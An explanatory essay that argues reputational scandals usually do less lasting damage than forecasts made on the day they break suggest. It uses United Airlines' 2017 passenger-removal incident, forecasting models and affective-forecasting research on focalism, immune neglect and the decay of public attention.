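# Why reputational controversies seem more consequential on the day they break than they prove to be, and how to correct for it

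## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A reputational shock is a sudden public disclosure or accusation that could change how people treat an organisation, a person or a movement, such as a leaked recording, a fraud charge or a video of staff mistreating a customer. Journalists, consultants and people inside the organisation usually judge the damage within hours, and many expect it to last. Some researchers think they overestimate it. A group at Warwick Business School analysed a wide variety of business scandals and concluded that the effect is only rarely as severe as people imagine. The group also listed exceptions, including Wirecard, a German financial company that collapsed after €1.9 billion vanished from its balance sheet.

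United Airlines had an ordinary controversy of this kind in 2017. On 9 April, aviation security officers in Chicago dragged a passenger, David Dao, off a full flight because he refused to give up his seat to airline staff, and a phone video of it spread around the world. Fox News' *Social media outrage pours out over United Airlines incident* (2017) quoted a branding executive who thought recovery might take years, and the head of a passengers' association who said the airline might not survive if passengers defected. In TheWrap's *United Committed ‘Brand Genocide’ With Passenger’s Removal, Says Crisis PR Expert*, one consultant made the accusation in the headline and another called United "brand bankrupt".

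United Airlines (2018) reported that it carried 148.1 million passengers in 2017, 3.4% more than in 2016, and that its revenue rose 3.2%. Its shares stood at $70.88 the day before the incident, fell to $67.75 a week after it and closed at $74.98 on 8 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Airlines’ passenger-dragging incident hasn’t hurt the bottom line* (2017). When the polling company YouGov (2018) asked travellers whether they would consider United for their next flight, 35% said yes on 10 April 2017, 18% a month later and 36% by 2 February 2018.

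### A forecast and an outcome

People overrate scandals if their day-one forecasts exceed the lasting effects, on average over many cases. A day-one forecast is a judgement of a scandal's lasting impact made while the story is new. The lasting effect is the damage that remains at a stated later date, compared with what would have happened without the scandal.

Most studies measure only the effect of a controversy. *Scandals not bad for business in the long term, study finds* (Hakner, 2015) describes University of Sussex research on share prices and operating performance after 80 American corporate scandals. In an article for Warwick Business School, Irina Surdu-Nardella described how she and two colleagues compared media reports of corporate misconduct with *Fortune* magazine's yearly ranking of admired companies. Such studies can show that lasting effects are often small, but not that anyone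 was wrong about them, since observers may have expected small effects all along.

A fair number of observers predicted that the damage to United would be short-lived. Lakshman Krishnamurthi, a marketing professor, told the NZ Herald that week to expect "a short kind of hit", and pointed out that Volkswagen and Toyota were selling plenty of cars after their own scandals. Eric Schiffer, the consultant who had spoken of brand genocide, said in the same report that people forget and that United would probably recover. In *United Airlines’ Stock Has Recovered After a Doctor Was Dragged Off*, Shen (2017) found the shares largely back to their old level by the Wednesday morning, so investors also expected only mild damage. YouGov thought it was too early to tell and suggested looking at what had happened to Delta Air Lines the previous August.

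Krishnamurthi and YouGov were both reasoning from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Two car makers and one airline make a small class, and both of Krishnamurthi's cases were recoveries. Still, the experts of April 2017 can appear to have made a large error of judgement or none, depending on whether one quotes only the gloomy ones or only the calm ones.

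### What "impact" has to specify

These forecasts can't be judged right or wrong until somebody specifies an outcome, an audience, a date and a comparison. For example, the branding executive who predicted "years to recover" was right about the public's general impression of United but wrong about people's willingness to book. YouGov found that the general impression rose for several months, then stalled well below its old level and was still there a year later.

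What people tell a pollster can also differ from what they buy. Morning Consult's *Backlash After United's Pet Scandals Less Severe Than After Dragging Video* (2018) reports that 44% of respondents in April 2017 said they would take a longer and more expensive American Airlines flight to avoid United, and 25% said so the following March. United still filled 82.4% of its seats in 2017. Seth Kaplan, an airline analyst, warned in the NZ Herald that the planes could stay full of people who had paid less. There is little support for his worry in United's average revenue per passenger-mile (one paying passenger carried one mile), which was 14.96 cents in 2016 and 14.98 cents in 2017.

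Audiences also react differently. United's own passengers reacted more sharply than travellers in general. The share of them likely to book again fell from 47% to 22% in thirty days, according to YouGov data reported by the Los Angeles Times (2017). Surdu-Nardella likewise cautions that her results rest on the opinions of financial analysts and executives and may not hold for customers or staff.

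The date matters because a bad fortnight does not show up in an annual total. Edison Trends' *Market Impacts of Flight 3411*, an analysis of emailed receipts, recorded a sharp decline in United's share of American bookings in the first full week. United's executives told Travel Market Report that they had seen no fall-off, though its president conceded that they had no quantifiable data. April traffic was up 7.6% on the year before, but that does not show whether bookings fell, because many of those passengers had bought tickets before the 9th and Easter fell in April in 2017 and in March in 2016.

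The hardest comparison to make is with a world in which the shock never happened, but the rest of the industry provides a rough substitute. In the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *BTS Statistics Release* (2018), passengers on all US airlines grew by 3.1% in 2017, and United's growth was slightly higher at 3.4%. United's passenger-miles grew by 2.8%, slightly less than the industry's 3.3%, a shortfall of about a billion passenger-miles. Whether the effect appears positive or negative therefore depends on the measure used. Both gaps are small, and both include the three months before the incident.

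The shock also affected the comparison group. Donnelly (2017), in *Here's Why Your PR Nightmare Might Not Be a Longterm Crisis*, reported double-digit falls in favourability for Southwest, Delta and American as well as United in the week after the video. But in YouGov's figures, Southwest's and JetBlue's own passengers became keener to book with them again. Comparing a company with its rivals understates the harm if the scandal hurts them too, and overstates it if they gain customers as a result. Event studies, which compare a share price after news with the price expected without that news, have the same problem. United's rebound to $74.98 is not an event study result, because it leaves out how other shares moved in those weeks.

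### A model with a lasting and a temporary part

A simple model keeps the two parts of the damage apart:

effect at time t = L + S × 2^(−t/h)

Here L is the lasting part, S is the initial size of the temporary part, and h is its half-life, the time it takes to fall by half. Suppose sales drop by 20% on the news, with L = 2, S = 18 and h = 2 weeks. Eight weeks is four half-lives, so by then the temporary part has fallen from 18 to about 1.1, and sales are about 3.1% below where they would have been without the news.

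A forecaster who sees the 20% drop correctly can still expect too slow a recovery or too much permanent damage.

| Percentage fall in sales | Day one | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens (L = 2, S = 18, h = 2 weeks) | 20 | 11 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Forecast with too long a half-life (h = 8 weeks) | 20 | 17.1 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Forecast with too large a lasting part (L = 10, S = 10) | 20 | 15 | 10.6 | 10 |

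At eight weeks, the mistaken forecasts of a slow recovery and of a permanent loss are almost the same, and each is more than three times the true figure. After a year, the slow-recovery forecast is nearly right, while the permanent-loss forecast is five times too high. A study with a single follow-up at eight weeks could not be used to distinguish them. The distinction matters because a company needs to borrow if it expects a slow recovery, but needs to shrink if it expects the loss to be permanent.

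The United polling roughly fits the curve if the decay is measured from the low point in willingness to book, 18%, which came a month after the video. By the third week of June, the figure had climbed past 24%. If L is zero, those two readings imply a half-life of nine or ten weeks, and the same curve gives about 34% for early February 2018, close to the 36% that YouGov measured. The figure then fell to 25% after a computer failure delayed 600 flights and a dog died in an overhead bin. The model can't account for new shocks like these unless one adds a term for each.

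### Selection at the peak

People notice a story when it is at its largest. Its salience, the degree to which it stands out and holds attention at the moment of judgement, is then at its highest. Almost anything they see of the story afterwards will be smaller, even if nobody has misjudged anything.

Sampling error adds to the effect. According to Donnelly, Morning Consult polls 200 adults a day about each of several hundred brands. With samples that small, a brand that half the public likes will appear to lose ten points or more from one day to the next about 2% of the time by chance alone. Among 300 such brands, that makes about seven a day. An analyst who labels those seven as crises will see most of them "recover" by the next reading. United's fall was far too large to be sampling error, but a milder form of the problem affects real scandals too, because those that reach the front page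 tend to be the ones whose first readings overstated the damage.

Published forecasts are also a selected sample. A reporter who calls five consultants has good reason to print the most alarming prediction, so newspaper archives may overstate the damage people expected. Later writers then select the cases that suit their argument, such as United to show that scandals pass or Wirecard to show that they destroy companies.

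Researchers can avoid selection bias by using a rule to choose cases before anyone knows how large each story will grow, and by collecting every forecast, not just the printed ones. For example, they could include every complaint a regulator receives in a given year, even those the press ignored. If selection is the whole explanation, the average forecast error in such a sample should be about zero.

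The calibration slope, a related statistic, measures how far outcomes move when forecasts move, and its ideal value is 1. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a test of four models for Covid-19 patients, reports slopes between 0.37 and 0.85, a sign that the models' high risk estimates were too high and their low ones too low. Scandal forecasters with a slope below 1 and a correct average would be overestimating the damage from loud controversies and underestimating it from quiet ones, which is a different error from expecting too much damage from controversies in general.

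### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A warning can also prove wrong because people heed it. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton included public predictions among the sources of unforeseen consequences, as Mica (2015) recalls in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had gone further in 1928, arguing that any economic forecast with authority and reach would change the activity it described and so could not be relied on. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the modern example of a traffic forecast that leads drivers to take another road.

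Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be accurate, a result that *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) extends. To illustrate with invented numbers, let p be the published probability of lasting damage, and suppose that a more alarming forecast provokes a stronger response, so that the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecaster who ignores the response publishes 60%, and damage then follows in 30% of cases. One who allows for it publishes 40%, the value at which forecast and result agree. The first forecaster's record looks exactly like a twofold exaggeration, even though 60% was the correct probability if nobody responded.

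United apologised, adopted ten policy changes and settled with Dao. Other airlines seem to have changed their habits as well. Airlines for America, the industry's association, reported that the number of passengers refused a seat against their will fell from 6.2 per 100,000 in 2016 to 3.4 in 2017. One of the more pessimistic experts in TheWrap had said that full recovery was next to impossible unless United did something much bolder than its chief executive's first statement. United did, so its later recovery does not refute his prediction.

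The response may not have caused the recovery. YouGov attributed the recovery to mergers that had left travellers with few airlines to choose from, and the NZ Herald put the four largest carriers' share of the industry at 85%. If YouGov is right, passengers would have come back without any new policies, and the pessimists did make a mistake by considering passengers' anger but overlooking their lack of alternatives.

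Separate forecasts for different responses can help settle such disputes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes an epidemic that a government will stop if, and only if, it expects one. No single forecast can be right, but a pair can, with one predicting an outbreak if the government does nothing and the other predicting none if it acts. For a scandal, the forecaster would give two estimates of the damage, one if the organisation stands firm and one if it apologises and changes its rules. If warnings proved wrong only because they prompted a response that prevented the damage, these conditional forecasts would be accurate, and the unconditional ones would miss mainly where the organisation responded strongly.

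In each case, we can observe the outcome with a response or without one, but not both. Organisations tend to respond most strongly to the worst scandals, so simply comparing those that responded with those that didn't would be misleading. The method also assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the organisation's response. This assumption fails if customers leave because an expert on television told them that everyone else was leaving.

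Accuracy is an odd test for a warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that if a model for guiding medical treatment is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed patients' outcomes.

### Forecasts and precautions

Much of what people say on the first day is advice. Two days after the incident, Lindsey (2017) wrote in *United Is Already Blowing a Chance to Save Its Reputation* that the airline must fundamentally change its approach if it hoped to keep its customers. This implies a prediction, but its purpose was to get United to act, and the advice could be good even if United was unlikely to lose customers.

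It can be sensible to take precautions against a loss forecast to be unlikely, because the value of a precaution also depends on what it costs and how much it might save. If a measure costs C and would certainly avert a loss of B, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds C/B. A company that can spend £2 million to avert a lasting loss of £100 million should do so at any probability above 2%, or above 4% if the measure works only half the time. Its directors may therefore hire lawyers while believing that the damage will almost certainly pass.

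Medicine has worked-out examples of such thresholds. According to *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, an economic analysis for American primary care found that a safety plan and a telephone call would be cost-effective if as few as 0.8% of the patients flagged went on to attempt suicide, so a doctor can have reason to telephone a patient without predicting an attempt. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7%.

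To separate alarm from belief, a researcher has to ask separately how likely serious damage is and what should be done about it. It helps to ask in private, reward accuracy, and include people who would not be blamed for being unprepared. If people sound gloomy out of prudence, they will give modest probabilities even when they recommend heavy spending.

### What an error of judgement would look like

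If the error is real, forecasts would still be too high on average when the researcher had fixed the sample in advance, the forecasters had allowed for the organisation's actual response, and they had nothing to gain from sounding worried. Researchers would need to follow up on several dates, for the reason shown in the table, and include a comparison group that the scandal had not affected.

Psychologists have proposed mechanisms that would produce such an error. Availability is judging how likely or important something is by how easily examples come to mind, and famous corporate collapses come to mind easily. Focalism is thinking about one event and ignoring everything else that will happen afterwards. Durability bias is overestimating how long an event's effect will last, usually its effect on one's own feelings. These mechanisms lead to predictions that the other explanations do not.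 For instance, if focalism contributes to the error, people who first list what else is likely to happen in the coming months should forecast less damage. Neither selection at the peak nor a taste for precaution would predict that.

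## Experiments on how people judge a fresh event

Psychologists have run a version of that last test using football games instead of scandals. Fans who first thought through an ordinary day of their own lives predicted that a win or a loss would affect them less. The experiment is part of research on affective forecasting, which compares the feelings people predict with the feelings they later report. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, call the field's main finding the impact bias, meaning that people often overestimate how intense their reactions to an event will be and how long they will last. Overestimating the duration is called durability bias. Researchers have proposed several causes, which would distort a day-one forecast in different ways.

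### Famous cases come to mind first

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea of availability in a 1973 paper. In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people judged most of them to be more common as the first. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people made this mistake because words that begin with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

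That result is now in doubt. Most English consonants are more common in first position, and the ones Tversky and Kahneman picked were exceptions. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider set of letters in German and found that availability did not explain people's estimates.

Another experiment in the 1973 paper more closely resembles judging a scandal. People listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other, and then said whether the list had more men or more women. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Others tried to recall the names instead, and on average remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

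Anyone who estimates from memory how often scandals ruin companies is drawing on a similar list. Wirecard is famous because it collapsed, whereas a company that lost some bookings for a month is harder to remember. A forecaster who relies on memory would therefore overestimate both the base rate of ruin and the lasting part, L in the model above. But availability can also produce the opposite error. Krishnamurthi's two car makers, for instance, had both recovered. If availability is at work, forecasts should lean towards whatever the forecaster remembers best. Most people may remember collapses best, but a marketing professor may not.

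### One difference among many

In 1998 David Schkade and Kahneman published a study of students in California and the American Midwest. *Affective forecasting*, Coleman's 2022 review for the Happier Lives Institute, reports that both groups rated their satisfaction with life at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet both predicted that Californians would score about 0.6 points higher than Midwesterners. Californians were more pleased with their weather, as the students expected, but the students overestimated how much the weather affected satisfaction with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman called this error the focusing illusion.

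Studies of illness show a similar pattern. In one that Coleman describes, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 on a nine-point scale, and people with a chronic condition such as diabetes or asthma rated theirs at 5.9. The healthy group had expected the patients to score 3.9, a gap six times as large as the measured one. In another study, kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, but a year later they reported a rise of 15.

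The California and chronic illness studies are relevant to scandals because participants judged other people, as a scandal forecaster must. Someone who asks whether the video of David Dao will put travellers off United is focusing on one difference between United and its rivals, but travellers also compare fares, timetables and airports. A forecaster can be right that the video disgusts travellers and still overestimate how much it affects their choice of flight. The analogy is loose because climate and chronic illness are lasting conditions, and neither study tracked people's reactions to news as it aged.

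### Recovery that people leave out

In 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and three colleagues proposed another cause, which they named immune neglect. When something bad happens, people reinterpret it until it hurts less. They do this largely without noticing, so they leave it out of their predictions.

Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, summarise the two best-known studies. In the first, assistant professors predicted that whether they received tenure (a permanent post) would affect their happiness for several years, but former assistant professors who had won tenure were no happier than those who had not. In the second, voters predicted before an election for state governor that they would be significantly happier a month later if their candidate won than if he or she lost. A month after the vote, supporters of both candidates were as happy as they had been before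 it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) statistically pooled many studies in a meta-analysis, *Accuracy and Artifact*. They put the overestimate at 0.69 standard deviations in the tenure study and 0.67 in the election study, which is between medium and large by the usual convention.

The tenure study compared different people, some waiting for a decision and others years past one. Those who were still bitter may have been less willing to fill in a questionnaire. The election result has better support, because Wilson, Gilbert and a colleague found much the same in the 1996 presidential election. Democrats expected Bill Clinton's victory to make them substantially happier a week later, but it made no difference. Republicans expected to be substantially less happy but were only slightly less happy.

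These comparisons establish an error but don't explain it. The 1998 paper tested the cause with a staged job interview in which every applicant was rejected. Some applicants believed that a single judge had rejected them, and others that a panel had. One person's verdict is easier to dismiss, and ten minutes later the applicants rejected by a single judge felt better than the others. People who predicted their feelings in advance did not expect this difference.

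Immune neglect should mislead the people whom a scandal hurts, such as an organisation's executives, staff and loyal supporters. They have a reason to look for a kinder interpretation and will probably find one sooner than they expect. A stranger who was angry about the United video had not been hurt himself, so immune neglect gives little reason to expect that the anger of outsiders like him will fade faster than predicted.

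Immune neglect also doesn't explain why the Democrats of 1996 overestimated how long they would be pleased, since people don't work to make good news feel less good. Wilson and his colleagues therefore proposed focalism as another cause. It is closely related to Schkade and Kahneman's focusing illusion.

### The football diary

If focalism causes the error, thinking about the rest of one's life should reduce it. Wilson and colleagues tested this on 88 students at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech who cared about football. One or two months before the universities played each other in November 1995, the students predicted on a nine-point scale how happy they would be right after the game and on each of the next seven days. They did this once for a win and once for a loss. They also predicted how much they would think about the game.

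About half the students, chosen at random, had first completed a seemingly unrelated questionnaire about a day shortly after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class, eating and seeing friends, and then filled in 24 blanks, one for each hour. This diary did not significantly affect their predictions for the day of the game. For the three days after it, the diary group expected to be closer to their usual mood and to think about football less than the other students did. From the fourth day on, the two groups differed little.

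To test whether the more moderate predictions were also more accurate, the researchers measured how fans felt after real games. In the autumn of 1997 they followed 263 fans at the same two universities for five weeks. On the Monday or Tuesday after a game, the students' happiness was almost unrelated to the result. Those at Virginia averaged 0.13 points above their starting level after a loss and 0.04 below it after a win. Some students also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only three of their 283 entries mentioned Saturday's game.

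In a third study, 27 Virginia fans provided both the predictions and the outcomes. Virginia beat North Carolina, and the next day the fans reported how happy they were.

| Change from the student's usual happiness, in points | Predicted after a win | Reported the day after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the diary | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| With the diary | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The diary group's error was about 60% smaller than that of the group without a diary. This is the paper's only direct comparison of accuracy with and without the diary, and it included very few people. The difference between the two errors was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10), although a test of the exact pattern the researchers had predicted was (p < 0.005). The diary group also started out happier, at 7.46 out of 9 against 6.71, which left them less room to predict a rise.

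### What the later studies ruled out

A busy day might moderate people's forecasts because they expect it to distract them from the event, or because they expect its pleasures and annoyances to cancel out the feeling. In the fourth study, 73 students imagined that a space shuttle had crashed into the Russian space station Mir and killed everyone on board both. Before predicting their happiness, one group filled in a diary of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, another filled in a diary of only neutral activities, such as cooking, and a third had no diary.

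Both diary groups made milder predictions than the third group (p = 0.02), and the researchers found no significant difference between the two diaries. The neutral diary should have had less effect if the diary worked through competing feelings, so the study shows that such feelings are not needed for the correction to work. They may still contribute to it, because with about 24 students in each group, a modest difference between the diaries could have gone undetected.

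The fifth study addressed a common concern in psychology experiments, that participants guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. The earlier diaries had named a date close to the dates in the forecast, which might have given the purpose away. This time, students in the diary group described a typical weekday. All 62 participants then imagined that an American-backed coup had overthrown Saddam Hussein and that special forces had freed hostages at an airport near Washington. The diary group predicted a rise in happiness of 1.08 points, compared with 2.16 in the group without the diary. Among those who also answered a question about how much they would think about the news, the averages were 5.79 out of 9 with the diary and 7.27 without it. When the researchers asked the diary group to pick the study's purpose from a list, nobody chose correctly.

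Thinking about a typical weekday worked, so people can correct for leaving out future events just by remembering that something else will happen, even if they don't know what. The exercise might therefore also help with forecasts about scandals, since people don't know on the first day what will later compete with a scandal for attention.

When students predicted their reactions to bad events, the diary barely changed their predictions for the day of the event and mainly moderated those for the days after. In the model above, this means that it shortened the half-life they expected but barely changed their estimate of the initial blow. A correction for scandals would ideally do the same, since the first drop in sales or approval is often real.

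Wilson and colleagues doubted they had found a general cure. They noted that the diary had only partly corrected the predictions in the first study, and that thinking about classes and meals might do little for someone imagining a lottery win or paralysis. A fraud charge that threatens a person's livelihood may be more like those events than like a lost football game.

### Blunders and outrage in other people's eyes

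A chief executive who has just watched the video worries mainly about what other people feel. In 2001, Kenneth Savitsky, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied this worry on a small scale. Across four studies, participants imagined committing a social blunder, failed at an intellectual task in front of others, or heard somebody describe them in an embarrassing way. They expected observers to judge them more harshly than the observers did. The researchers traced part of the error to focalism, meaning that people who had failed were preoccupied with the failure and overlooked the other things that shape an observer's impression.

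This comes closer to reputation than the football studies do, because it compares the judgement a person fears with the judgement others make. But the mishaps were minor and harmed only the person who suffered them. Observers have much less reason to be lenient about an injured passenger than about a failed puzzle, so the finding should carry over better to a spokesman's gaffe than to fraud or abuse. It also concerns impressions formed at the time, so it doesn't show how long a bad impression lasts.

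Organisations now often learn from social media how people feel. William Brady and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how much moral outrage they had felt when writing political messages, and had other people read the messages and estimate the writers' outrage. The readers inferred more outrage than the writers had reported. Readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated it more. In further experiments, people who overestimated the outrage of individual writers went on to overestimate the whole group's outrage.

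A press officer who spends the first evening reading replies may therefore think the public is angrier than it is. She would then overestimate the initial damage, even if her forecast allowed for a quick recovery. The estimated size of this error relies on what the writers said about themselves, and some may have played down their anger when a researcher asked. The study also did not measure whether anyone changed what they bought or how they voted.

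### The dispute over how researchers ask the question

In most experiments on affective forecasting, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general. After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues argued that many participants take the first question to mean how they will feel when thinking about the event. Because these participants later report their general happiness instead, they appear to exaggerate the event's effect even if their prediction was sound.

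Wilson and colleagues had already considered this objection in 2000. They wrote that reminding voters of the 1996 election before asking how happy they were had not removed the bias. They had also asked 15 football fans a less ambiguous question, how often they would be in good and bad moods after a game that their team went on to win. The fans still predicted more good moods and fewer bad ones than they later reported.

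Levine and colleagues tested the objection during the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, 394 students who favoured one of the candidates predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. After his victory, half of them reported how happy they were in general, and these students had overestimated their reactions, as in earlier studies. The other half reported how happy they were about the result. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, felt as unhappy about it as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters felt slightly happier than predicted. The correlation between prediction and report was 0.89 for students asked about the result and 0.30 for those asked about their general happiness.

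In a separate study, between 75% and 81% of the students who received the general question said they had understood it as a question about the election. The researchers then tried to clear up this misunderstanding by asking some students, before a midterm exam, to predict how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their mood, and then how happy they would be in general. Most students got a lower grade than they had expected. Those who had answered only the general question were 1.94 points happier than they had predicted, while those who had also answered the two extra questions were 0.63 points happier, an error two-thirds smaller.

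A meta-analysis of 84 studies with 9,870 participants measured, in standard deviations, how much people overestimated their feelings. The amount depended on when and how researchers asked people what they felt.

| Question about experienced feelings | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How people felt in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How people felt about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

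Only the figure of 0.80 differed significantly from zero. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine's group had left out contrary studies, misclassified others, made coding errors and pooled conditions that earlier researchers had designed to produce opposite results. Their corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53. They also raised the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the studies whose coding was most in dispute. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) report these revised figures in their response, *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. They rejected the recoding but pointed out that the general question after a delay still produced the largest overestimate.

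The response also contained a new experiment, modelled on one from Gilbert's 1998 paper. One group read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other groups read the whole story. Those who reported their feelings at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly below the prediction. Those who first answered questions about matters such as the quality of the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral video for two minutes averaged 2.93. The experiment reproduced Gilbert's result only when participants did something else between reading the story and reporting their feelings.

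Researchers disagree mainly about how well people predict the strength of their feelings while an event is on their minds. The evidence that people predict this badly is weaker than it looked in 2000, and how much weaker depends on coding decisions that outsiders can hardly settle. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much they will think about an event. Levine and colleagues even suggest that errors about frequency and duration may account for most of the impact bias.

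However, few studies measure duration directly. Most compare a predicted feeling with a reported one at a single date, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work. As with the sales forecasts in the earlier table, a single measurement cannot show which mistake people made.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to fully explain the effect of the football diary. Planning a whole day may have made students realise that the question was about their happiness in general, but it also lowered their estimates of how much they would think about the game, and that question has no such ambiguity. The clarifying questions about exam grades, by contrast, made predictions of happiness more moderate without reducing how much students expected to think about their grade. Focalism and misunderstanding both seem to occur, and each seems to need its own remedy.

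Questions about scandals have a similar ambiguity. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their moods before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday moods were no worse than before, yet they reported intense anger, sadness and anxiety when researchers asked about the attacks. Similarly, customers may still condemn a company whenever a pollster mentions it but seldom think of the scandal when they shop.

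### From feelings to an organisation's future

Participants in these experiments predicted moods, life satisfaction and other people's opinions, but not what would happen to an organisation. Applying the results to a scandal therefore takes several steps, and researchers have tested some of them better than others.

Anyone forecasting the effects of a controversy on the day it breaks has to judge how strangers will react. The studies of California, chronic illness, blunders and online outrage all provide direct evidence that people exaggerate strangers' reactions. They provide weaker evidence about how long those reactions last, because none compared a forecast of how anger would fade with the anger that remained.

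Timing is another problem. The football fans made their predictions weeks before the game, whereas someone forecasting the effects of a scandal has already seen it and may be angry or frightened about it. Some evidence suggests that focalism continues after an event. Wilson and colleagues report that when people looked back on the 1996 election, they overestimated how happy they had been after it, though by less than they had when predicting. The job applicants and newspaper readers came closest to making a forecast on the spot, but the researchers followed them for only minutes.

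Scandal forecasts also look much further ahead than the forecasts in the football studies. Wilson and colleagues suspected that focalism gets worse with distance, because people know they have other things to do next week but imagine next year as empty. Their evidence was only indirect. In one experiment they cite, students who estimated how they would spend the coming week took more account of how busy they would be than students who estimated the same for a week a year away. If they are right, forecasts of a scandal's effects after a year contain a larger error than the football studies suggest.

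The link between feelings and behaviour is the least tested, since none of these experiments recorded a purchase, a vote or a donation. Polls partly fill this gap. The travellers who told Morning Consult that they would go out of their way to avoid United were predicting their own behaviour with the video fresh in their minds. Focalism should inflate such predictions, but United's planes may also have stayed full because travellers had few other airlines to choose from.

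Focalism leads people to overestimate how long an event will stay on everyone's mind, so it should distort forecasts most when the harm depends on customers, voters or donors continuing to think about the scandal. Some damage does not depend on public feeling or attention. Wirecard's money, for example, was missing whether or not anyone was paying attention, and courts, regulators and lenders can keep acting on a disclosure long after the public has lost interest.

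The diary exercise made students' forecasts of their own happiness less extreme in repeated experiments and more accurate in one small experiment. A forecaster who lists a company's other business for the coming year before estimating the damage from a controversy applies the same idea, but none of these experiments tested whether it improves forecasts of sales, votes or membership.

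## How quickly public attention to a controversy fades

Football fans expected to think about a game for days, but they mostly didn't. Researchers can also check how long a whole population's attention lasts by counting news articles, searches and posts. Forecasters can use these counts to estimate how much attention will remain after a week, a month or a year.

### Hours, days and weeks

How quickly attention fades depends on how it is measured. *Measuring the impact of hits* (2026) reports a decay time of 195 minutes for readers' comments on BBC news items, so the rate of new comments halves about every two and a quarter hours. A controversy lasts longer than attention to any single article because reporters keep writing new ones.

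Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau (2018), in *Brand crises in the digital age*, studied online outrage. They searched German tweets from 2012 to 2014 for the word "shitstorm", the usual German term for a wave of online anger, together with any of 700 brand names. They kept the 78 cases in which at least ten tweets covered the same event on one day, and treated a case as over when more than three days passed without a new tweet about it. By that rule, the typical case lasted about ten days and drew about 370 tweets. Both figures are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few huge cases than ordinary averages are.

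Only the biggest stories become media storms, which are sudden, sustained surges of coverage. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023), in *When it Rains, it Pours*, looked for them in 4.2 million online news articles from April 2020 to December 2021. They used a language model to group articles about the same story, and counted a story as a media storm if it ran for at least a week and at least five outlets gave it 3% or more of their coverage over a three-day period.

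Ninety-eight stories qualified, including the harassment scandal of Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. They lasted 15 days on average, with a median of 11 and a maximum of 54. Average coverage rose for about three days, fell steadily until day ten and then declined much more slowly. Earlier analyses of two outlets had found average durations between 14.5 and 16.7 days. All these figures overstate how long an ordinary controversy stays in the news, because a story that ended after five days could not qualify.

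### A fast phase and a slow phase

The change of pace at around day ten also appears in what people look up. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, collected daily views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after 8,684 deaths of notable people, 123 terrorist attacks, 43 aviation accidents, 37 mass murders and 34 earthquakes. They fitted this curve:

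S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

S(t) is views t days after the peak, as a share of peak-day views. The first term is an exponential, which shrinks by the same proportion every day. The second is a power law, which shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of days doubles. Igarashi and colleagues interpret the two terms as two groups of readers, one with a passing interest and one with a lasting interest.

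The median β was about 0.4 in every category, so the fast part halved in less than two days. The median α ranged from 0.22 for deaths to 0.48 for earthquakes. In all five categories, the slow part typically overtook the fast part 10 or 11 days after the peak.

Suppose an article gets 100,000 views on its peak day, with β = 0.42, α = 0.3, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.02, so that the slow part takes over at about day 11.

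| Days after the peak | Fast part | Slow part | Views that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,700 | 2,000 | 67,700 |
| 7 | 5,300 | 1,100 | 6,400 |
| 11 | 990 | 970 | 1,960 |
| 30 | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 300 | 0 | 360 | 360 |

A single exponential curve can match the first week or the later months, but not both. A curve fitted to the first week predicts less than one view on day 30, when the article gets 720. Fitting the decline between day 30 and day 100 instead gives a half-life of more than four months, which is too slow to match the first week. The slowly declining part of the traffic never exceeds 2% of the peak, but it accounts for about a third of all views in the first 300 days.

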